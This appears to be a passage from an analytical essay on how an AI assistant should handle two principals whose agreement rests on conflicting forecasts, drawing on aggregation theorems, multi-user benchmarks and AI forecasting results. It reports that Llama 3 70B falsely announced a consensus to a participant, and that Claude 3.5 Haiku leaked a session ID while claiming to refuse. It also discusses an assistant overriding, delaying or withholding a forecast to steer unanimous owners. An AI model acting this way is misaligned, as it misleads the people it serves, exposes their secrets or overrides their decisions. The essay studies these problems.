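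The assistant could also offer bets. If Ana would pay up to 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 when the regulator approves, her forecast appears to be 0.8. But this inference works only if a dollar is worth the same to her after either ruling. If a dollar would be worth twice as much to her after a rejection, because the firm would be poorer, she would pay only about 67 cents with the same forecast of 0.8. Brandl notes that choices don't determine a single forecast when the value of an outcome depends on the event that produced it. Ana and Ben care a great deal about the ruling, so bets would be a poor guide to what they expect.

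### Asking about outcomes and forecasts separately

Asking the owners is simpler, but the wording matters. If the assistant asks "Why do you want to sign?", both might reply that the contract will be good for the firm, which sounds like a shared reason. Mongin acknowledges that whether an agreement counts as spurious depends on how one describes people's reasons, and that people who disagree on their reasons under one description might agree on them under another. In his model, only probabilities and utilities count as reasons, so the assistant should ask about the two separately.

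It could first ask each owner, "If we sign and the regulator approves, will you be better or worse off than if we hadn't signed?" and then ask the same about a rejection. Ana would answer "better" and "worse", and Ben would answer "worse" and "better". Opposite answers are a warning, but they don't prove that the agreement depends on conflicting forecasts. If the disappointed owner got 5 instead of 0, and both owners put the chance of approval at 0.5, each would expect 7.5, which is better than 6.

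The assistant could settle the matter with a second question, "How likely would approval have to be for you to want this contract?" Ana would say above 60 per cent, and Ben would say below 40 per cent. These ranges don't overlap, so the agreement fails the common-forecast test. The assistant can apply the test this way without putting either owner's utilities on a scale or asking what ruling they expect. With three or more possible rulings, a single threshold isn't enough, and the assistant would need the owners to rate the outcomes.

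The owners' actual forecasts are still useful because they show how much each person's forecast would have to change before they changed their request. People may struggle to give a percentage, but the assistant can begin by asking which ruling they think is more likely. It should ask each owner separately, since Ben's answer is less informative if he has just read Ana's.

In *Illusion of Alignment*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested questioning participants separately about conversations that end in apparent agreement. In their opening example, a technical lead tells an engineer to learn Torch before debugging it. The lead means an old version of the software, written in Lua, but the engineer studies the modern PyTorch. In their method, an AI model reads such a conversation and writes multiple-choice questions, which the participants answer independently. Different answers point to a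 disagreement that the conversation did not reveal.

The researchers tested this on 300 generated conversations with hidden disagreements planted in them, using another model to play the participants. They scored each question-writing model on F1, which combines the share of its questions that found a genuine disagreement with the share of planted disagreements it found. GPT-5.4, the best of nine general-purpose models, scored 32.2% when asked to list the hidden disagreements and 49.5% when it wrote questions. A small model trained for the task scored 51.8%. In 18 real meetings with 43 participants, the trained model found an average of 2.89 disagreements per meeting that the participants confirmed they had not voiced.

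Liu and colleagues trace the main difficulty to private information that never appears in the conversation, so a more capable model may do only a little better from the same transcript. Their participants also disagreed about what they had agreed to do, whereas Ana and Ben understand the contract the same way. Ana and Ben should be an easier case because the assistant already knows to ask which ruling each of them expects, and their answers will show the disagreement immediately.

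### Keeping track of who said what

The answers are useful only if the assistant keeps track of who gave them. Chat models usually have a single role for "the user", so an application that serves a team has to put everybody's messages into that role with names attached. Yang and colleagues tried three ways of labelling the speakers and found that the format made little difference, but that serving several people at once was harder than serving one.

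One of their tests asked a model to schedule a meeting. In half of the 216 scenarios the simulated participants gave their availability at the start, and in the other half the model had to ask for some of it. GLM-5.3, the most successful model, arranged a valid meeting in 85.2% of the first group and 75.0% of the second. Yang and colleagues then took four older models, kept the calendars the same, and replaced the participants with a single organiser who knew everyone's calendar. Success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 63.0% to 94.4%. Much of the difficulty therefore came from dealing with independent people rather than from the scheduling itself.

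In one conversation, Llama 3 70B proposed 10:30 on Wednesday, and a participant, Rupert, replied that he could only manage 11:00 or 14:00 that day. The model announced a consensus on 10:30 anyway and told Rupert it had found a time that worked for him. An assistant that made this kind of mistake with Ana and Ben might report that they had discussed the ruling and settled their differences when they had not.

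Other mistakes would be easier to catch. If the assistant swapped the owners' forecasts but recorded their values correctly, each owner would seem to expect only 2 from a contract they had asked for, which should prompt the assistant to check its notes. But if it recorded Ana's forecast and hopes as the view of the whole firm, both requests would look sensible and its records would not show the conflict.

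Yang and colleagues also tested whether models could carry out instructions from several users at once. In some cases, the users made incompatible demands and the model had to follow the person with the most authority. Most models did worse on these cases than on compatible requests. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 86% to 62% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) tried to improve these results with software that surrounds the model. A component called the Gatekeeper records what each user is allowed to see. A Mediator decides whose demands take priority, separate Workers write a reply to each user, and a ComplianceChecker then tests the replies against fixed rules. The table shows the average percentage of requirements that each model met with and without this software, on 187 sets of compatible requests and 368 sets of conflicting ones.

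| Model | Compatible, without | Compatible, with | Conflicting, without | Conflicting, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.2 | 98.2 | 87.0 | 97.4 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 91.4 | 98.1 | 85.1 | 95.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.4 | 96.1 | 58.1 | 92.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 42.2 | 91.2 | 30.9 | 78.1 |

The comparison somewhat favours Harness-MU, because the software can check a reply with the tests used for scoring and then ask for a revision. But in Fan and colleagues' own measurements, these revisions added only about 2 to 8 points, so they don't account for the largest gains.

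Neither paper includes a test in which users agree for conflicting reasons. "Compatible" means only that one set of replies can meet everyone's requirements. These requirements concern matters such as length and wording, and no user makes a forecast. In a typical conflict, one user wants a text to end with "Yours sincerely" and another wants "Best regards". Ana and Ben would count as compatible, and a model could get a perfect score without ever asking why two users wanted the same thing.

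### What may happen when the owners compare forecasts

Suppose the assistant tells each owner what the other expects. Their forecasts are 0.6 apart, so if each moves a third of the way towards the other's forecast, Ana will be at 0.6 and Ben at 0.4. Both will then expect exactly 6 from signing, the same as from not signing. If they move any further, both will drop the request. If Ana doesn't move but Ben goes above 0.4, he will drop the request, and the contract can't go ahead without him.

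How far they should move depends on where their forecasts came from. Suppose both started at 0.5. Ana then heard a remark from an official that was four times as likely if the regulator was going to approve the product. Ben saw a ruling on a similar product that was four times as likely if the regulator was going to reject theirs. By Bayes' rule, Ana's forecast rises to 0.8 and Ben's falls to 0.2. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, they cancel out, so both forecasts would return to 0.5 once the owners shared what they knew. Each owner would then expect 5 from the contract and withdraw, which means they had agreed only because neither had seen the other's evidence.

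Ana and Ben may instead have the same evidence and interpret it differently. Mongin cites Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem about two people who start with the same probabilities and then learn different things. If their new probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that the other knows them, and so on, the probabilities must be equal. So if owners still disagree after a full exchange, they must have started from different assumptions, or at least one must doubt the other's reasoning or honesty. Brandl thinks the duel is plausibly a case of such doubt. A gentleman who hears that his opponent is also confident may conclude that the man is vain.

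If neither owner changes their mind, their consent is still better informed than before. The assistant should make sure they understand each other's forecasts, because Ben could say "sign" again without having read the message. It could ask each of them what the other expects.

### When people agree and are all wrong

An assistant that looks only for conflicting forecasts will miss another problem, which Mongin's urn example illustrates. Two people each privately draw a ball from an urn in which one ball in ten is white, then judge whether the number of white balls drawn is odd or even. There are three possibilities:

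| Balls drawn | How often | What the two people say | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both black | 81% | Both say "even" | Even |
| One of each colour | 18% | One says "odd", the other "even" | Odd |
| Both white | 1% | Both say "odd" | Even |

Each person judges sensibly on the evidence they have, but whenever both say "odd", they are wrong. The assistant can correct the mistake by telling each person what the other said. Both then realise that the other ball is white too, so they change their answers to "even". Hearing each other's new answer gives them no reason to change again.

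Mongin expects the same difficulty whenever people have different private information, the observer sees their conclusions but not the information, and they don't tell each other their conclusions. An assistant that talks to each principal privately can easily create the last of these conditions. Mongin also conjectures that no fixed number of exchanges will always be enough, because someone could construct a case in which people still agree on the wrong answer after the last one.

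Mongin and Marcus Pivato later called this kind of problem "complementary ignorance". Brandl illustrates it with a race between three horses. Two people can jointly choose one of two bets. The first pays each of them $1 if horse 1 or horse 2 wins, and the second pays each $1 if horse 3 wins. At first they think all three horses are equally likely to win. Then one person privately learns that horse 1 can't run, and the other privately learns that horse 2 can't. Each now gives horse 3 a probability of one half and is indifferent between the bets. But horse 3 is the only horse that can run, so the second bet is certain to pay.

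If Ana and Ben want the same thing and both put the chance of approval at 0.5, comparing their forecasts would not reveal a problem. The assistant has to ask what each of them knows, including whether either has heard something from the regulator that the other hasn't.

### What asking can cost

Asking takes time, and an offer may lapse before both owners reply. If the chance of this is 10 per cent, each owner's expected loss is 0.1 × (8 − 6) = 0.2 units by their own forecast. They would also tire of answering questions about every minor purchase.

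Confidentiality is a more serious difficulty. Ana may have given the assistant her forecast in private, perhaps because an official had spoken to her off the record. The assistant can ask Ben what he expects without mentioning her. But if it asks only when it has noticed a conflict, Ben can infer from the question that Ana disagrees with him. Asking the same questions before every large contract would be safer.

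Even a vague warning can reveal a lot. Suppose the assistant tells Ben only that no shared forecast would make both owners gain. Ben knows he would gain at any forecast below 0.4, so Ana must gain only at forecasts of 0.4 or more. Since she wants to sign, he can deduce that she puts the chance of approval at 0.4 or more, at least twice his own figure. The assistant should therefore ask Ana's permission before saying anything that depends on what she told it in private. If she refuses, it can still encourage the owners to discuss the ruling with each other, provided it would do the same for any contract of this size.

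AI models do not always keep secrets. In another of Yang and colleagues' tests, a model guarded restricted information, such as a salary database, while simulated users tried to obtain it by falsely claiming authority, applying pressure or playing a role. GPT-5.6 Sol withheld the information from unauthorised users 99.9% of the time but gave it to authorised users only 60.4% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful to authorised users, at 84.1%, but its privacy score fell from 99.7% in the first round of conversation to 91.1% in the tenth. In one conversation, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused an unauthorised request, then gave away a secret session ID while still saying that direct access was prohibited. An assistant would leak Ana's forecast in a similar way if it refused to disclose it and then told Ben that he was probably underestimating the chance of approval.

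With Harness-MU, all four models had perfect privacy scores, and the share of authorised requests they fulfilled rose by 28 to 39 percentage points. The privacy scores were perfect largely because the secrets were fixed strings, such as passwords. The ComplianceChecker blocks any reply that contains a string on a protected list, and the benchmark counts leaks by looking for the same strings. Nobody could write such a list for Ana's forecast, because the assistant could reveal it in many ways without using her name or a number.

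Harness-MU also protects users by keeping their conversations apart. Each Worker receives only one person's messages, which prevents the Worker that replies to Ben from leaking what Ana said, but also from detecting that she disagrees with him. A system could give both owners' forecasts only to the Mediator, which would compare them and tell the Workers what to ask. The Mediator in Fan and colleagues' version checks only whether the users' demands are compatible, so a developer would have to add the forecast comparison.

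Asking too much can also ruin a deal that both owners have good reason to make. Under the safe contract, for example, both owners gain whatever the regulator decides, but Ana expects to gain 3.4 units and Ben only 1.6. If the assistant reveals these figures, Ben will learn that Ana expects to gain more than twice as much as he does. He might demand a payment before he agrees, and the contract could fall through while they argue. The assistant can avoid this by asking each owner only whether the contract would leave them better off under each possible ruling. Both would answer yes in every case, so the assistant would have no reason to ask more.

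### The incentive to hide reasons

Brandl points out that complementary ignorance disappears if people can exchange their information and have a common interest in doing so. The two people betting on the horses have that common interest, but Ana and Ben do not, because Ana wants the contract and may lose it if Ben learns what she knows.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a related problem in which several people show a robot what they want by performing a task themselves. The robot infers their preferences and then acts to maximize their total reward. But each person cares only about their own reward and may gain by exaggerating. Someone who mildly prefers one result can pull the robot's compromise in their direction by behaving as if nothing else mattered.

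Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to show how hard this is to prevent. A procedure is straightforward if everyone always has a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do. Gibbard proved that every straightforward procedure either limits the group to two possible results, lets one person choose from a fixed set of results, or picks at random among procedures of these kinds. Fickinger and colleagues also show that, for a widely used family of learning methods, a computer can quickly find the lie that most benefits the person telling it.

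Ana and Ben have only two options, so the assistant can use a procedure in which neither gains by misstating what they want. It signs exactly when both owners ask it to. If the assistant also considers their reasons, an owner can gain by misstating those. Suppose it refuses to sign whenever their forecasts conflict. If both owners explain themselves honestly, each gets 6. If Ana instead claimed that either ruling would suit her, the contract would pass the common-forecast test, the assistant would sign, and she would expect 8.

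Rewarding accurate forecasts would not remove this temptation. Statisticians have scoring rules that pay people the most, on average, when they report their real probabilities. But Ana can truthfully say 0.8 and lie only about how she would feel after a rejection, and no ruling could prove that she had lied.

An assistant that asks questions and then does what the owners decide creates a weaker incentive to lie. Ana now loses the contract only if Ben changes his mind, not just because their reasons conflict. But she still has a motive to keep quiet about the official's remark, or to tell Ben that she expects a rejection too. Groups that use such an assistant regularly may also learn which answers lead to further questions and agree on a story in advance. The assistant would then know less about their reasons than if it had never questioned them.

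Fickinger and colleagues propose relying on behaviour that has consequences of its own. If people perform a task for their own benefit while the robot watches, they lose something by exaggerating their preferences. They prove that when rewards are whole numbers no higher than M, everyone has a best strategy that doesn't depend on the others if people weight the direct results of their own work more than M times as heavily as the robot's action. This condition is demanding, but smaller stakes also help. When three voters choose between three options, the proportion of preferences that would give someone a reason to vote dishonestly falls from a third to a ninth if the direct results and the robot's action count equally.

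Ana and Ben's assistant could apply the same idea by looking at what the owners have already done at their own expense. If Ana has rented a warehouse that would be useful only in the mass market, she probably expects approval, whatever she tells Ben. Renting a warehouse is harder to fake than an answer in a chat window. But like any other choice, it doesn't settle what she expects, because she might want approval so badly that a small chance was enough for her to rent it.

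### When asking is worth it

The assistant should ask only if the answer could change what the owners want. Under the safe contract, no forecast would make either of them withdraw, so there is nothing to gain by asking what they expect. There is also nothing to gain if the assistant has a record of them already discussing the ruling at length. The answer is more likely to change what they want when their forecasts are close to the point at which they would change their minds. At 0.8 and 0.2, each has to move more than a third of the way towards the other before both withdraw. At 0.65 and 0.35, a sixth of the way would be enough.

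We can weigh this possibility against the delay with a rough calculation. Suppose that if the owners talk, they will either both move to 0.5 and withdraw, or not move at all. If they withdraw, each gets 6 units instead of a contract they would by then value at 5, a gain of 1 unit. If they don't move, talking only adds a 10 per cent risk of losing the offer, an expected loss of 0.2 units each. Asking is then worthwhile if the chance that they will change their minds is more than one in six. If the risk of losing the offer is only 1 per cent, a chance of about one in fifty is enough.

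Higher stakes strengthen the case for asking because a short conversation takes the same effort whether the contract is worth a hundred dollars or a million. The owners would reasonably resent questions about a box of printer paper, but a few minutes of their time is justified when a contract will determine what kind of business they run. If Ben would lose his home after a bad ruling, the assistant should ask even when he seems unlikely to change his mind.

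If the owners can easily undo the decision, the assistant can sign first and raise the conflict afterwards. Before signing, it has to check who can undo the decision and when. If either owner can cancel during the two weeks before the ruling, the owners lose little by signing first and talking later. A right to cancel after the ruling is worth much less if it requires both signatures, because the owner who got the ruling they wanted will refuse to sign.

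Ana and Ben could make this easier by deciding in January what the assistant may tell them about each other's forecasts. Neither knows then who will have something to hide, so both have reason to accept a rule that would protect them from the other's mistakes as well as their own. They might let the assistant reveal a conflict between their forecasts before any contract above a certain value, but not the source of either person's information. Ana could then keep the official's name to herself, and the assistant would have her agreement to tell Ben that she expected approval.

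## Replacing the group's forecasts with the system's own

An assistant that tells Ana and Ben about their conflicting forecasts still leaves the decision to them. If it overrides them, it has to rank signing against not signing by its own standard. Economists usually give such an evaluator one forecast and one utility function for the whole group. Such an evaluator can't respect every unanimous preference unless it sides with one person.

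### The impossibility theorem

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, studied procedures that produce a group's forecast and values and then choose the option with the highest expected utility. They assumed that:

- The group's forecast depends only on its members' forecasts, and its values only on its members' values.
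- If all the members have the same forecast, the group adopts it.
- The group never chooses an option if everyone would expect to do better, by their own forecast, from another.

They proved that the only procedures meeting all these conditions copy one member's forecast.

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, found a similar problem for a single group with fixed forecasts and values. He assumed that the evaluator and every group member meet Savage's consistency conditions and the evaluator obeys the Pareto principle. Under some technical restrictions, the evaluator must take its forecast or its utilities from one person.

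The contract example shows how this happens. Suppose an evaluator gives Ana's utility a weight of w and Ben's a weight of 1 − w, and puts the probability of approval at q. Not signing scores 6, and signing scores

10 × [wq + (1 − w)(1 − q)]

With equal weights, the expression in brackets is 0.5 whatever the value of q, so signing scores 5. No forecast will make the evaluator favour the contract, even though both owners want it. The evaluator can favour signing only if it gives one owner's utility more weight and also leans towards that owner's forecast. For example, if it gives Ana's utility a weight of 0.8 and adopts her forecast of 0.8, signing scores 6.8.

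A forecast that leans towards Ana's is enough for this contract, but other agreements restrict the forecast further. Suppose the firm will receive a tax refund if the regulator approves the product, and both owners rate the refund at 10 and no refund at 0. Ana expects 8 from it and Ben expects 2, so both would rather have a certain payment that they rate at 8.1. An evaluator that respects this preference can't put q, the probability of approval, above 0.81. Repeating the argument with payments ever closer to 8 shows that q can't be above 0.8. The same argument with a refund that depends on rejection shows that q can't be below 0.2.

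Now suppose business improves until each owner rates the status quo at 7.9. Both still expect 8 from the contract and want to sign, so the evaluator must score signing above 7.9. As the status quo approaches 8, the expression in brackets must approach 0.8. That expression is a weighted average of q and 1 − q, neither of which can be above 0.8. It reaches 0.8 only if q is 0.8 and Ana has all the weight, or if q is 0.2 and Ben has all the weight, so the evaluator has to adopt one owner's forecast and ignore the other owner's interests.

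The owners want the same thing in the refund cases, but their agreement on the contract is spurious. Mongin explains that the general proof also applies the Pareto principle to at least one agreement of each kind, so the proof fails if the principle doesn't cover spurious unanimity. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's restricted principle avoids the impossibility this way.

Siding with Ana doesn't satisfy the stronger version of the Pareto principle either. If Ben wants a quieter office and Ana doesn't mind, the stronger version requires the group to prefer the quieter office, but an evaluator that ignores Ben's interests is indifferent. Mongin's 1995 paper proves that, under the same technical restrictions, no evaluator can satisfy this version. The restrictions rule out, for instance, a group in which one person's forecast is a weighted average of the others'. Without these restrictions, a solution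 that doesn't side with one person may exist.

An impartial system that always maximizes expected utility for the group will therefore sometimes refuse what everybody wants, and better engineering won't prevent it. According to Mongin, most economists who discuss the theorem would accept this, because they consider consistency essential and would rather give up the Pareto principle. He objects that they still have to explain why an observer must be as consistent as an individual. The question matters even more for an assistant that takes instructions, since it can carry out a unanimous request without ranking the options.

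### When the evaluator is allowed to be unsure

Letting everyone be less precise avoids the theorem only if their ranges of forecasts overlap. Suppose everyone, including the evaluator, has a range of plausible forecasts, like Kurata and Nakamura's two politicians, and accepts a ranking only if every forecast in that range supports it. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* describes a 2016 theorem by Danan and colleagues about this case. An evaluator that obeys the Pareto principle may use only forecasts that are plausible to everyone whose utility it counts. If Ana's range is 0.6 to 0.9 and Ben's is 0.1 to 0.4, the evaluator has to ignore one person's utility. If their ranges are 0.45 to 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.55, it can count both by using forecasts between 0.45 and 0.55.

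Wider ranges help because people reach fewer unanimous judgements when they are less sure. At 0.45, Ana would expect only 4.5 from the contract, so she would no longer judge signing to be at least as good as not signing, and the evaluator would have no unanimous judgement to violate.

The paper itself, first released in 2025, shows that this escape is fragile. It allows some forecasts to be more plausible than others. One option now counts as at least as good as another if, under every forecast, its expected utility falls short by no more than that forecast's tolerance, which is zero for a person's most plausible forecasts and can grow as forecasts become less plausible. For example, at 0.5, signing the contract is worth 5 to Ana and not signing is worth 6, so if her tolerance there is 1, that forecast doesn't stop her from favouring the contract.

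The evaluator can now give everyone positive weight only if at least one forecast is among the most plausible for all of them. If Ana considers 0.51 most plausible and Ben considers 0.50, the evaluator must ignore one of them, however similar their views are otherwise. The paper notes the same condition in research on markets, where people whose most plausible forecasts don't overlap can't reach a Pareto-optimal outcome without betting against each other.

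Few groups will meet this condition exactly, but preferences of this kind can be inconsistent in another way. Someone may consider option A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, without considering A at least as good as C. The paper acknowledges that such preferences may describe people better than they guide social decisions.

### Refusing with and without a forecast

For the original contract, an assistant can reject the owners' forecasts without replacing them with its own, because not signing has the higher total whatever the regulator decides. This holds as long as neither owner's units count for more than one and a half times the other's.

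Suppose the contract is worth 16 to Ben, instead of 10, if the regulator rejects the product. He expects 0.8 × 16 = 12.8 from signing, and Ana still expects 8. If their units count equally, the expected total is 10q + 16(1 − q), or 16 − 6q. This exceeds the 12 they get from not signing only if q, the probability of approval, is below two thirds.

| Probability of approval | Total from signing, original contract | Total from signing, 16-point contract | Total from not signing |
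|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (Ben's forecast) | 10 | 14.8 | 12 |
| 0.5 (the average) | 10 | 13 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 11.8 | 12 |
| 0.8 (Ana's forecast) | 10 | 11.2 | 12 |

An assistant whose own forecast is 0.7 would refuse to sign the 16-point contract, while one whose forecast is 0.6 would sign it, so the conflict between the owners' forecasts doesn't determine whether the assistant signs. The owners' agreement narrowly passes the common-forecast test, because both would gain if they shared a forecast between 0.6 and 0.625.

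Someone who objects to the first refusal has to dispute how the assistant weighs the owners' interests. Someone who objects to the second can also say that the assistant has misjudged the regulator, so it matters where its forecast comes from.

### Using the system's own probability

The simplest replacement for the group's forecasts is the system's own estimate. The ex post school allows this because it counts unanimity about outcomes but not about choices made under uncertainty. Its evaluator can respect everyone's view of the possible results and still assign its own probabilities to them.

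But such an evaluator could also overrule people whose forecasts agree. Suppose Ben shares Ana's hopes as well as her forecast, so that both rate approval at 10 and rejection at 0. Each expects 8 from signing, for the same reason. An assistant that puts the probability of approval at 0.5 would score the contract at 5 for each of them and refuse anyway. The argument began with spurious unanimity, but it would also justify overruling any group that is more optimistic than its assistant.

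### Pooling the owners' forecasts

A pooled forecast keeps the decision closer to what the owners believe. Brandl's rule, which averages everyone's forecasts and puts their utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, would use a forecast of 0.5 for Ana and Ben. In the 16-point contract, however, the rescaling matters more than the average. If 16 is the best result Ben could get, it becomes 1 and his status quo of 6 becomes 0.375, because the extra 6 units make each of his original units count for less. Ana's status quo is 0.6. Not signing then scores 0.975 and signing scores 1 under either ruling, so the rule favours signing whatever the forecast.

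Averaging has its own problem, because the result can depend on whether the assistant averages the forecasts before or after updating them on new evidence. Suppose a leaked memo is two and a half times as likely to exist if the regulator is going to approve the product as if it isn't. Ana's forecast rises from 0.8 to 0.91 and Ben's from 0.2 to 0.38, which gives an average of 0.65. But if the assistant averaged the forecasts before reading the memo, it would start at 0.5 and move to 0.71. In the 16-point contract, with the owners' units counting equally, it would sign at 0.65 and refuse at 0.71.

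*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) avoids this by combining forecasts geometrically. For a yes-or-no event and two people with equal weight, the assistant multiplies their odds and takes the square root. Before the memo, Ana's odds are 4 to 1 and Ben's are 1 to 4, so the pooled odds are even. After the memo, Ana's are 10 to 1 and Ben's are 0.625 to 1, so the pooled odds are 2.5 to 1, a probability of 0.71. The assistant gets the same answer if it pools the forecasts first and then updates on the memo. Dietrich proves that, given continuity and a minimal version of the Pareto principle, a group can both maximize expected utility and update consistently only if it combines values by a weighted sum and forecasts geometrically. One drawback is that anyone who gives an event a probability of zero can force the group's probability to zero.

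*(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (Yang 2024) argues that the order of averaging and updating should sometimes matter. In one example, Alice thinks there is a 90% chance of no disease outbreak and a 10% chance of a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. Both then learn that there is an outbreak, so Alice becomes certain that it is mild. Someone who hears only their new forecasts might reasonably consider mild and severe equally likely. Someone who also heard the old forecasts would trust Alice less, because she had thought an outbreak unlikely. Averaging the old forecasts and then updating gives a mild outbreak a probability of only 1 in 11.

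Yang therefore applies the requirement that order not matter only to cases where the experts already agreed on the probability of everything the news rules out. In those cases, the news can't show that one expert predicted better than another. Simple averaging meets this weaker condition. The same reasoning suggests that the assistant should use 0.71 after the leaked memo. Ana had more reason than Ben to expect such a memo, so it counts in favour of her judgement. The assistant can get this figure by averaging only if it has kept the owners' original forecasts.

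The most serious objection to both pooling methods is that they can't replace finding out what the owners know. Suppose Ana and Ben each started at 0.5, and each then heard a different piece of evidence that was four times as likely if approval was coming than if it wasn't. Both forecasts are now 0.8, and so is any reasonable average of them. But if the pieces of evidence are independent, together they raise the probability to 0.94. Mongin's urn example, in which two people agree and are both wrong, led him to question averaging for the same reason.

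### Withholding judgement

The assistant could instead evaluate each contract under every forecast from 0.2 to 0.8, as in Brunnermeier and colleagues' belief-neutral comparison. That comparison counts against signing the original contract but is inconclusive for the 16-point contract, where the total from signing ranges from 11.2 to 14.8 depending on the forecast.

This rule is more modest than the others, but someone must decide which forecasts to keep, and Kurata and Nakamura show how that choice can go wrong. In a second version of their example, the politicians agree that the reform is worth 30 in one state of the world and −70 in the other, compared with 0 for the status quo. The reform is therefore worthwhile only if the good state has a probability of at least 0.7. One politician considers any probability from 0.6 to 0.8 plausible, and the other any from 0.2 to 0.3, so neither would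 say that the reform is at least as good as the status quo. Yet the group could keep only the forecast of 0.8 and adopt the reform under the rules that Danan and colleagues allow.

Kurata and Nakamura rule this out with a further condition. If all members have the same tastes over the possible results and none of them judges one option at least as good as another, the group must not judge it so either. They prove that the group must then keep at least one mixture of each combination of its members' forecasts. For instance, it would have to keep at least one forecast between 0.3 and 0.6, at which the reform looks bad.

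The main objection is that an assistant that reaches no verdict must still either sign the 16-point contract or leave it unsigned, and the rule doesn't cover that choice. The case for signing seems stronger, because the assistant has found no reason to set aside what both owners asked for.

### Doubting everyone

Yang also describes a case in which a decision-maker rejects experts' unanimous advice because they disagree about why it is right. A buyer is considering an antique that could be good in either of two ways, each worth a gain of 100, or bad in one way, with a loss of 200. If all the experts are certain of the same good possibility, the buyer trusts them. If some are certain of the first and the rest are certain of the second, they still agree that the purchase is worth 100, but the buyer may wonder whether any of them understands antiques. Buying stops being worthwhile once the buyer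 puts the chance of the bad possibility above one in three.

Ana and Ben's safe contract could raise the same worry. It pays both owners well whether the ruling is approval or rejection. But if Ana were certain of approval and Ben certain of rejection, an assistant might suspect that neither had considered a third possible ruling, under which the contract would ruin them.

Yang finds this doubt less plausible when the experts know the subject well or represent the range of opinion in society. The doubt also gives no reason to expect errors in one direction, since people who misjudge the regulator may be too pessimistic or too optimistic. An assistant needs a specific reason to fear a third ruling, and if it has such a reason, it can tell the owners.

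### How well AI systems forecast

In 2026, AI systems became about as accurate as the best human forecasters on standard questions. One measure is ForecastBench, which compares them with "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50, and one who is always certain and always right scores 100. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the best specialised AI system 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 on average, and language models without special tuning just over 61. Even the best forecasters remain far from certainty, since someone would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% probability to each of a list of events that all happened.

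The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July 2026. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms. These questions often concern one-off events, as Ana and Ben's does. However, the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and answered different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the comparison for this two-year gap. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, adds that the benchmark shows forecasters the market price for the platform questions, and that by August no forecaster had demonstrably beaten it.

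The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the first problem by giving people and AI systems the same questions over the same period and hiding the people's answers from the AI. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, and a score of zero means the teams did equally well. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. In summer 2026 it scored −0.26, a gap far too small to show that the professionals were better (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Professionals still took the top four individual places. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus competition that August.

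An assistant with one of these systems could probably predict the regulator's ruling better than Ana or Ben could from public information. It might still do worse than Ana if an official had told her something in private.

To choose between signing and not signing, the assistant must also predict what will happen to the firm in each case. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls this kind of prediction a conditional forecast. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters at this, and they were preparing a new test.

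Even a good conditional forecast may not show what the contract would cause. Firms that sign such contracts might grow faster because confident firms are more likely to sign them. Alexander suggests that an AI system could separate causation from correlation by forecasting many combinations of circumstances, which would be too much work for people. To test this, researchers are using Freeciv, a strategy game that they can replay from the same point with one decision changed. Ana and Ben can't replay their year, so if the assistant refuses to sign, they will never find out whether it was right about the contract.

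### What a better forecast justifies

Better forecasting gives the assistant no reason to refuse the original contract, because the total is lower under either ruling. Its case for refusing depends on how it compares Ana's interests with Ben's, and a good record of predicting elections and interest rates doesn't make it a better judge of that.

The forecast matters in the 16-point contract, but the assistant can share it with the owners. Suppose the assistant puts the chance of approval at 0.7 and the owners believe it. Ana expects 7 from signing and still wants to go ahead. Ben now expects 0.3 × 16 = 4.8 and withdraws, so there is no unanimous request left to override. If the owners hear the forecast and the reasons for it and still want to sign, the assistant can refuse only by putting its judgement above theirs. Similarly, an investment adviser isn't entitled to ignore her client's orders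 just because she has a better record than the client. The assistant would need another reason to refuse, for example that the owners had delegated the decision or were risking somebody else's money.

Informing people and maximizing their total utility can also lead to different results. Suppose the assistant's forecast is 0.5. The 16-point contract then has an expected total of 13, compared with 12 for not signing, so an assistant that maximizes the total would choose signing. But if it tells the owners its forecast and they believe it, Ana expects only 5 and withdraws. The assistant could get the contract signed by withholding its forecast, which is a good reason not to base what it tells the owners on maximizing the total.

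Harford argues that making a forecast is often valuable because of the thinking it requires, and that people who leave it to a machine miss that benefit. He cites research by Philip Tetlock and colleagues in which taking part in forecasting tournaments tended to reduce political polarisation. The assistant could ask Ana and Ben to work out their forecasts before it reveals its own. They might discover why they disagree, which they could not learn from a bare figure of 0.7.

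### Declining, delaying and doing something else

Declining openly is the most limited form of override, because the owners can still sign for themselves. The assistant only has to defend the claim that signing is worse than not signing.

Delay is often milder still when the owners use the time to talk. But after the ruling, the disappointed owner would refuse to sign either the original or the 16-point contract. An assistant that waits for the ruling has therefore decided against signing, even if it describes the delay as caution.

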